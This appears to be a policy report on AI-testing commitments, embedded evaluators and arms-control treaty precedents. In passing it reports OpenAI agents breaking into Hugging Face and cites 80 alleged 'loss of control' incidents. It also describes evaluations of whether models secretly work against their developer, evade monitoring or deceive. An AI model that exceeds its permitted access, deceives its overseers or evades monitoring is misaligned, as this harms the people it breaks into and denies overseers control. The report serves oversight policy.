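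*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all sixteen companies against a rubric, using public information. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. They may have kept their promises better than the others, or they may just publish more, since a firm that tested carefully but published nothing would score badly. The rubric also covers promises on other subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content, so the totals don't measure testing alone. The government is partly at fault because it accepted vague wording and set up no way to monitor what companies did.

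The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds and promised to publish them in a safety framework. By November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework.

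Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve existing frameworks using criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate written plans and don't show whether companies carried them out. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but find many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among the twelve would score 54%. A convener can use that figure in negotiations, because a developer can't easily call a practice impossible if a competitor already follows it.

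Some companies' accounts of their testing are easier for outsiders to check than others. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies about outside testing before release, OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another answer mentioned outside organisations without identifying them. A journalist could ask METR whether OpenAI's answer was true, but could not check the other answer this way. OpenAI also has voluntary agreements with both governments' testers, and says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign them.

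### New promises in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published risk reports, some of which outsiders review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of the February risk report. METR saw some of the unpublished evidence behind the report, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

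In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can follow a model through training instead of testing only the finished product. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can also verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments.

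On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is not legally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common auditor or testing method, so each company could comply in a different way.

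### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators followed on 16 November. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements. The terms in the table come from Transluce's announcement, statements by Apollo and OpenAI as quoted by others, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

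| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Task | Assess risks | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Find out how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
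| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

The other two OpenAI agreements are also limited. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

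OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

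The pilots still go well beyond what outsiders had before. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer, they had six days on site in all. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publicly report which access requests OpenAI turned down. Other evaluators could copy that last term with almost no effort.

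A bigger gap is that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls such checks the primary job of an embedded evaluator. He also notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as support for its commitments under the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The accord sets no minimum level of access, so a company can satisfy it with much less than employee-like access. Conveners negotiating a joint text should watch for this, because a company can use a weak common promise to justify dropping a stronger one of its own.

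Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety staff, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees now have a reason to keep quiet, and only written protection for people who speak to evaluators would remove it.

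Keeping evaluators financially independent of developers is another difficulty. Anthropic argues that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate, but it pays Accenture directly as one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and they have run a joint business group since December 2025. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this relationship with an open letter in which evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of that kind. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but few nonprofits can afford to work on those terms with every developer.

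The accord's text gives no deadline for hiring an auditor. But CNA, reporting on a later meeting between US officials and the signatories, said the companies had agreed to hire one by 31 December. It is therefore too early to call the other signatories late.

### When a promise is enough

A simple example with invented numbers shows why companies keep some promises and break others. Two firms each decide whether to test a new model properly. Testing costs a firm 1. If both test, each gains 3 from public trust and fewer accidents, for a net gain of 2. A firm that tests while its rival doesn't gets none of that gain and also loses 2 in sales, for a net loss of 3. If neither tests, both get 0. The result then depends on what a firm gains by skipping tests while its rival tests.

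| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 2 | −3 |
| Firm skips, if cheating pays 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm skips, if cheating pays 3 | 3 | 0 |

If cheating yields 1, a firm does better by testing when its rival tests, because testing then yields 2. It will still skip the tests if it expects its rival to skip them, so it needs assurance that the rival will test. Let p be the probability that the rival tests. Testing is then worth 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, and skipping is worth p, so testing is the better choice once p exceeds 3/4.

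Assurance gets harder with more firms. Suppose six firms decide independently, and one firm skipping testing is enough to hurt all those that test. Each firm then needs at least a 75% chance that all five rivals will test, so it has to be about 94% sure of each one.

If cheating pays 3, a firm does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. Both firms will then break a promise to test, even if they sincerely prefer a world in which everyone tests, so they need inspections and a penalty. If an inspector catches a cheat one time in four, a penalty of 4 cancels the extra 1 that a firm gains by cheating on a rival that tests. A penalty of 8 lowers the value of skipping to 3p − 2, where p is the probability that the rival tests, so a firm will test as long as it thinks p is at least 50%.

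Ordinary testing probably resembles the case in which cheating has a payoff of 1, because testing costs little compared with training a model and a developer wants to know about most faults anyway. Delaying a release after a bad result looks more like the case in which the payoff is 3, because a rival can take the developer's customers in the meantime. Anthropic's February change fits this reading, since it made the company's promise to pause conditional on competitors.

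OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is counterevidence, because the company did not wait for its rivals to do the same. But it made the decision after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another accident could have badly damaged the company. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Such pressure makes cheating less profitable, though it may fade once the incidents are out of the news.

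A convener can seek voluntary promises on testing now, but should not rely on any that would require a company to delay a profitable product. Governments will probably have to enforce such delays.

When a developer promises to test its models, someone still needs to check that it does. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares several ways to do this. A reviewer can grade a company against the promise as written, but vague promises leave the grade open to interpretation. The company can instead turn each promise into a control, a specific step that leaves a record. For example, "We test thoroughly before release" could become "nobody can publish a model until the head of testing has signed the results". Accountants already audit controls in finance, so firms such as Accenture know how to do it. But a company can choose controls that are easy to meet,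 so an evaluator should approve the list before the audit starts.

### Commitments that wait for enough signatures

A commitment that takes effect only when a set number of firms have signed gives them some assurance, because a company can sign early without the risk of testing alone. If the payoff from cheating is 1 and all six firms have to sign, a firm gains nothing by refusing, because the others are not bound without its signature. Once the last firm signs, each knows that the others have promised and that all of them do better by keeping the promise.

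A threshold of five works less well. The sixth firm can stay out and sell to customers who don't want to wait, and in the example each of the five that test ends at −3, which is worse than having no agreement. In practice, a small firm with a weak model does little harm by staying out, but the market leader could ruin the arrangement. The threshold should therefore name the most important firms or require a share of frontier models, like the 70% threshold for governments suggested earlier.

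Requiring every firm to sign gives each one a veto, which recreates the problem of consensus among companies. Willing firms could instead start without a reluctant one and be allowed to suspend their duties if a non-signatory overtakes them. Anthropic's new policy has a similar provision, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead. In a joint commitment, an outside body should decide whether signatories have been overtaken, because otherwise any signatory that wants to leave could claim to be falling behind.

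If a firm can get 3 by cheating, a threshold would get all six firms to sign, because they prefer 2 to 0, but each would then quietly skip the tests. A long list of signatories is no evidence that a commitment works if nobody checks whether they keep it.

### Competition law

The law also limits what rival companies can agree with each other. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. Setting a common standard is usually acceptable. In its guidelines, the European Commission looks favourably on standards if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and all firms can use the standards on fair terms. A published method for testing AI models' hacking ability could meet these conditions.

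An agreement between competitors to hold back products is legally riskier, even if their motives are good. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had been discussing technical standards, as AI developers now plan to do under the accord.

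A testing commitment should set a minimum and leave every firm free to do more and advertise that it does. Companies should not tell each other when they plan to release a model or what they will charge. They can send test results to a government institute, which can publish them or pass on a summary. The decision to delay a release is best left to a government or to each company separately, and the model norm gives a company's rivals no part in it.

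Official encouragement doesn't necessarily protect companies from competition law. American firms generally need a statutory exemption, which a president's signature on a voluntary accord does not provide. A convener who wants firms to agree on more than test methods should get advice from competition authorities before the first meeting.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. But the same fact can be both relevant to safety and valuable to a rival. For example, details of how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives its users, and may also help a competitor build a better one.

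Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, has this level. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access. A forum could adopt these levels, as long as the level depends on the model's risk and not on how much the company likes the evaluator.

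OpenAI has a stricter rule for what evaluators learn in conversation. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it also lets the company delay the publication of an embarrassing finding.

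Technology can help testers keep their tests secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test that used secure computation, and the computation itself took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff, who write of privately run tests that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them. It doesn't help an evaluator who needs to read training records or interview staff, so contracts and trust still matter for most embedded work.

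### Small developers and open weights

A thorough assessment costs about the same whether the company has fifty employees or five thousand. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or two years of one person's work. Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to spare small firms by applying frontier rules to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions free them from compliance costs. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same assurances from every supplier, whatever the law requires.

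A forum can lower the cost of testing for small firms by having government institutes test their models for free, or by paying evaluators from a common fund that large developers contribute to according to revenue. The fund would also make evaluators more independent, because no developer would pay its own evaluator directly. Small firms with highly capable models should still make the same basic promise to test.

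Open-weight models make some promises easier to check, because any competent team can repeat a developer's tests without asking permission. But the developer can't recall such a model after release, and users can train it further to remove its safeguards, so a promise to fix faults later is worth little. The developer should promise to give outsiders the model before release and let them try to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would.

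### Who writes the rules?

Critics fear, with some evidence, that leading companies will write norms that suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Under the accord, the companies being assessed will also meet to set the standards. CNBC reports that critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

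Industry has also weakened a government plan. A draft order of May 2026 would have given the US government 90 days to review frontier models before release. Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback, according to an adviser cited by PPC Land. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government asks for only a month under the order he signed in June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order (Fortune, 2026). Their praise doesn't show that they asked for the shorter review. The only critic of the draft whom PPC Land names is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

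Incumbents' support for binding law is hard to interpret because they may also gain from tests that smaller rivals can't afford. After the Paris summit in 2025, Anthropic said that governments needed to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, went further and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. A company that only wanted weak rules would be unlikely to propose an agency with the power to stop its own products, but a company might propose one if it expected to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

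Government institutes have run joint exercises and written their own guidance, so the usual reply to critics, that only developers know enough to write good tests, is less convincing than it was in 2023. Governments can therefore do the drafting, while developers advise and then sign at the end.

A convener can also check whether a proposed norm would make its sponsors change anything. If a company already does everything it proposes, the norm mainly turns its present practice into a standard for its rivals. A convener could avoid this by building the norm from the best practices of all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored. Such a norm would score 54% on their scale, 20 points above Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, so even Anthropic would have to do more than its written plan required.

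## What to do when a participant blocks agreement

A convener still has several options after a formal objection. The group can soften the text until the objector accepts it, or the chair can publish a summary that nobody has to endorse. If the others want to keep the text unchanged, they can adopt it over the objection, take it to a body that votes, or write their own treaty. The later options generally do more harm, by damaging relations or losing members.

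Objections to procedure are easier to work around. When Russia blocked the agenda of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, delegates continued in informal meetings, as Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). But the formal meeting, where Russia had a veto, still had to adopt whatever they produced.

### Softer words

The last night of that conference is a good example of what is lost when a proposal is softened. In October, Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). His proposal was already a compromise, because seven governments wanted a draft in 2027.

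Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by the campaign group Lex International, describes what happened next. On Friday afternoon the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. By about two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty. Russia still refused, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which were gone from the text by half past three.

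The majority had therefore given up the treaty before it knew whether that concession would be enough. A convener should first ask for the objector's complete list, then offer concessions as a package that lapses if the objector refuses it. It also helps to ask what the delegation has authority to accept. Delegates told Løvold that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If so, no text that still called for negotiations could have won Russia's agreement without new instructions from Moscow.

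Stanciuc relays a Politico report in which a Brazilian diplomat said supporters accepted the final text because they feared leaving with nothing. Accepting it kept every party in the talks and a protocol possible, but supporters will face the same vetoes in 2028.

### A chair's summary

In March 2021, the first UN cyber group open to all members could not agree on a set of proposals, including ideas for new norms. The chair, Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, moved them from the draft report to a summary for which he alone was responsible. States then adopted the shorter report by consensus, and the next open group kept referring to the proposals in the summary.

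If a participant blocks agreement on a report, the chair can easily publish a summary instead, but the objector has to tolerate it. At a 2023 preparatory meeting for the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran objected even to listing the chair's summary among the meeting's documents, and the chair gave way. A convener can avoid that argument by settling at the start that the chair may publish a summary whether or not the group agrees on a report.

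### Adopting a text over an objection

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum that later became the OSCE, made decisions by consensus. In January 1992 its members agreed on an exception, now known as consensus minus one. In cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of a state's commitments, the other members could act without that state's consent, but only by taking political steps outside its territory.

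They used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. A year later Yugoslavia refused to let the organisation's observers stay in Kosovo and two other regions while it remained suspended, so they left. Yugoslavia did not return to the organisation until November 2000.

The rule lets members act against a state that has broken an existing commitment, but it doesn't let them adopt a new norm over an objection. It also removes only one veto, so one ally can still protect that state by objecting. Even a broader version would not have produced a treaty mandate in November 2026, when both Russia and the United States were resisting one.

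Sometimes a chair declares consensus despite an objection. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico adopted a package of decisions although Bolivia objected. She argued that consensus did not give one delegation a veto, and the decisions stood. Two years later in Doha, the chair overruled Russia in much the same way. In June 2013 Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine, held up the agenda of one of the main climate committees for an entire two-week session, demanding a debate on how the talks made decisions. Bolivia either had no such means of retaliating or chose not to use them. Before overruling an objector, a chair should consider what else that state could obstruct.

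### A vote in the General Assembly

The nuclear test ban treaty is the clearest case of states getting around a veto by moving a text to another forum. In August 1996 India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, objecting that it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect without India. India also stopped the Conference from sending the text to the General Assembly. Australia then submitted the same text directly to the Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

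The vote opened the treaty for signature but could not make any state sign it. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. At the end of 2025, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of India, the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Only two states supported India in the Assembly, but India could still keep the treaty out of force because the states opposing India had made its ratification a requirement.

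The Arms Trade Treaty avoided this mistake. Three states blocked the text in March 2013, but the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote five days later, and any fifty ratifications were enough to bring it into force. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020. Russia never signed, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

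In both cases negotiators had a complete text, and supporters put it to a vote unchanged. Amending it would have reopened the bargains on which majority support depended. The Assembly could not do the same for autonomous weapons in October 2026, because there was no treaty text to adopt. The 163 states that voted in favour were only calling for negotiations.

### A treaty among willing states

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines but still allowed antipersonnel mines that were detectable and either self-destructed or lay in marked and guarded fields. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a total ban before the end of 1997.

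The rules for the Oslo negotiations on the Mine Ban Convention allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it couldn't get them. The other states adopted the convention on 18 September 1997 without needing a vote, and 122 states signed it in December.

Negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar course. In November 2006, a CCW Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing states to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. Only states that had endorsed the aim could participate fully in the final round in Dublin, so an opponent could not join just to obstruct. On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and 94 signed it that December.

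| Treaty | Time to an adopted text | In force | Large states outside at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | Three weeks after India's block | No | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Arms trade, 2013 | Five days after the block | December 2014 | United States, Russia, India |
| Mines, 1997 | Under a year after Canada's invitation | March 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
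| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Fifteen months after the Oslo meeting | August 2010 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |

The two separate treaties are much stronger than what the CCW offered. Both ban use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and give members deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land. But most states that had refused to negotiate them in the CCW also refused to join them.

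Those states kept working on cluster munitions in the CCW, which considered a draft protocol in November 2011. It would have banned munitions made before 1980 and allowed states to keep many newer ones, some only for a transition period. The United States argued that the protocol would cover countries holding most of the world's stocks. This time the treaty's supporters blocked agreement, because they feared that a weaker deal would make weapons they had just banned look acceptable. About fifty states said the draft lacked consensus, and the talks ended without a protocol.

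The supporters may have been right to protect their treaty, but they also gave up some restraint on the largest holders. Once some states have a strong treaty, they insist on stronger terms in the old forum, which makes agreement there harder.

### Did outsiders change their conduct?

There is some evidence that they did, though a treaty's influence is hard to separate from other causes. The test ban has the best record. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. But the United States and China, which signed the treaty and never ratified it, had not openly tested since signing as of the end of 2025. They had other reasons to stop, since both could maintain their weapons by simulation. The treaty's monitoring network, which grew partly out of the seismologists' trials, also operates even though the treaty is not in force, so a state that tests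 should expect others to notice.

Campaigners against landmines publish a yearly survey, the Landmine Monitor. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and the survey now lists about a dozen that still do or reserve the right to. Most of those that stopped joined the treaty banning mines, so they aren't evidence of its effect on outsiders, but Egypt and Israel stopped without joining. The United States suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty didn't cause that suspension. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in 2017 that the ban had constrained even great powers that rejected it.

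Events since then have weakened his argument. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty. The record on cluster munitions is similar. The last American manufacturer, Textron, said in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Yet in July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks.

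Some members have also left treaties they had joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. ThePrint attributes the recent European withdrawals to Russian threats. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the Mine Ban Convention, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war.

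Only five of the treaty's more than 160 members left, but they were where the treaty mattered most, along the border of a large producer that had never joined. When a hostile neighbour keeps a weapon, a government will give up its own only as long as it thinks the neighbour won't attack.

### Should the autonomous weapons talks leave the CCW?

Løvold ended his account of November by writing that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to act elsewhere. They have a large majority to build on, since 95 of the CCW's 128 parties supported a treaty, according to Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*. RBC-Ukraine reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American proposal for five more years of talks and said that states can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months, which is how long the cluster munitions treaty took.

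States negotiating outside the CCW could also write stronger rules. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that behave unpredictably. A text that Russia and the United States can each veto is unlikely to include either prohibition. The prospects inside the CCW may be getting worse. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reports that it was hard to find anyone to chair the Review Conference, and that the Eastern European Group gave up its right to nominate a president.

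The best argument for staying in the CCW is that the countries building these weapons are in it. Antena 3 reports that Ukraine, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. China and Iran had abstained in October on the General Assembly's call for negotiations, so their interest may depend on the forum. The Swiss foreign ministry called the November mandate a significant step forward, in a statement that appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

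Before the conference, the ICRC (2026) also pointed out that the CCW had banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use. This is better evidence for acting early than for using the CCW, because few armies wanted those lasers, while many want autonomous weapons. The mine ban is an imperfect precedent too. Investigators can find a mine and identify its maker, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a human pilot. States outside a treaty would therefore find it easier to deny using autonomous weapons, and public disapproval would put less pressure on them.

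Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argued that nobody could claim that work in the General Assembly or a separate process would endanger the CCW's work, which already had a long-term mandate. But the events of 2011 suggest that a separate treaty could well lead its members to block a weaker protocol in Geneva. Advocates of a separate treaty should expect this, though they might still prefer that outcome.

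Article 8 of the CCW also provides a route to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any party can propose a protocol in writing, and that the UN Secretary-General then asks all parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 parties, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. The 95 supporters would exceed that threshold, as would the 70 parties that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted in September.

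However, Article 8 settles only whether the conference meets. Opponents would still insist that it adopt any protocol by consensus, and some of the 95 might refuse to break the habit of consensus to call the meeting. Still, a majority could force negotiations explicitly aimed at a treaty, which it failed to get in November.

Campaigners have threatened to leave the CCW before. After one session ended without agreement on new law, Amnesty International UK called for an outside process like those on mines and cluster munitions. When the Sixth Review Conference failed in December 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw new hope that treaty negotiations would begin in 2022, but they did not. Russia and the United States have little reason to fear the threat because nobody has carried it out.

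States that want a treaty should therefore spend the two years taking part in the expert group while one government, as Canada and Norway once did, starts drafting a text with others and announces a date for adopting it. If the expert group recommends a binding protocol in 2028, these states can fold their draft into it, and if not, they will have a text ready. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that progress has been slow partly because the debate has been reduced to whether to negotiate a treaty. States could, for example, agree on how to test autonomous weapons before they settle the legal form.

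### What each option would mean for AI testing

Softer wording would help less in talks on AI testing than it did in Geneva. Leaving a text's legal status open reassures a state that fears a treaty, but a testing norm is voluntary anyway. The likely objections concern access to models and delays to their release. If the drafters change "an outside institute repeats the tests" to "developers consider outside testing where appropriate", every company can claim to comply. They would do better to drop the clause or let the objecting state opt out of it.

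A chair's summary is more useful for AI testing than for weapons rules, because a rule about targeting needs states' consent to have authority, while a test method mainly needs to work. If nine governments like a way of measuring a model's hacking ability and the tenth does not, the chair can publish the method and the nine can use it the next day. But the summary can't settle what level of hacking ability should stop a release.

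Adopting a norm over a government's objection makes sense only if that government isn't needed to carry it out. If no frontier developers are based in its country, the norm covers as many models as it would if the government had agreed. If most frontier developers are based there, the other governments have adopted a norm for companies they don't control, and may have annoyed the government that does. Something like consensus minus one could still help later, by letting members suspend a government that promised to share its testers' results and then withheld them.

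A General Assembly vote would give a norm wide support, including from countries that use AI models but don't build them. The Assembly is badly suited to writing test procedures, so it should vote on a finished text. The current American government also resists global regulation of AI, and might treat the vote as a reason to stop cooperating elsewhere. The test ban treaty also shows a risk in the arrangement suggested earlier, in which a clause takes effect once states with 70% of frontier models accept it. If one state has more than 30%, it can block that clause indefinitely. Setting a date after which the other states may apply the clause among themselves would limit that power.

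Whether willing governments should go ahead alone depends on how many outside developers would follow them. Suppose they can either accept a weak text that covers every frontier model or write a stronger one without the reluctant state. Let W be the ambition of the weak text and S that of the strong one, w the share of frontier models trained by the willing governments' companies, and f the share of all other models whose developers follow the strong text anyway. On the crude measure of ambition times coverage, going ahead is better if

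S × (w + f(1 − w)) > W

With invented values of 2 for the weak text and 6 for the strong, separate one, the strong text has to cover more than one-third of models to be worth more. If the willing governments' companies train 20% of the models, the developers of about 17% of the rest must also follow it. If those companies train only 5%, which may be closer to the position of the Network without the United States, the share rises to about 30%. This measure probably overstates the value of the separate text, because one dangerous model that nobody tested can do harm in every country.

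Developers outside the group have more reason to follow its testing norms than armies outside the landmine ban had to follow the ban. A developer may lose customers if a group of governments buys only tested models, while an army that keeps its mines loses little if Norway disapproves. The smaller the group's market, the weaker that incentive. But a government that stays out can tell its companies not to give foreign testers early access. Members would then have to test models after release with ordinary user access, so they would learn less and be too late to prevent the release, though they could still examine open-weight models in full.

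Governments could draft the 1997 landmine ban without the largest producers because it bound only its members. An AI testing group can also proceed without a government that blocks agreement if it limits the text to duties its members control, such as what their institutes publish and what their ministries buy. It should leave out any duty that only the absent government's companies could perform, and let that government join later without renegotiating the text, as China joined the Arms Trade Treaty seven years after abstaining.

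Members also need to plan for pressure to leave. If a government's companies delay their models while a rival's do not, it may decide that the norm puts it at a disadvantage, as the Baltic states did with the mine ban. The text could require a departing member to give six months' notice and publish an explanation, which would give the others time to offer a narrower exemption instead.

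## Turning an agreed norm into binding law

A voluntary testing norm becomes binding when a legislature, regulator, court or contract attaches a legal consequence to ignoring it, even if the wording stays the same. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its voluntary code explains how developers can meet certain legal duties, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers who breach those duties.

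### Four routes to legal force

The most direct route is a statute that names a standard and requires people to follow it. In the United States, for example, a private association publishes the National Electrical Code, which is binding only where a state or city has adopted it. A new edition appears every three years, and some places still enforce an old one. AI tests go out of date much faster than wiring rules. If a statute names the 2027 edition of a test annex, developers may have to keep running tests that no longer distinguish between strong models. If it names "the latest edition", the experts who update the annex are in effect writing national law, which some constitutions may not allow. As a compromise, a regulator could adopt each new edition by public notice.

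A statute can instead set a general duty and let a regulator accept a code of practice as one way of meeting it. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show in some other way that it meets the duty. The EU took this approach for the most capable AI models.

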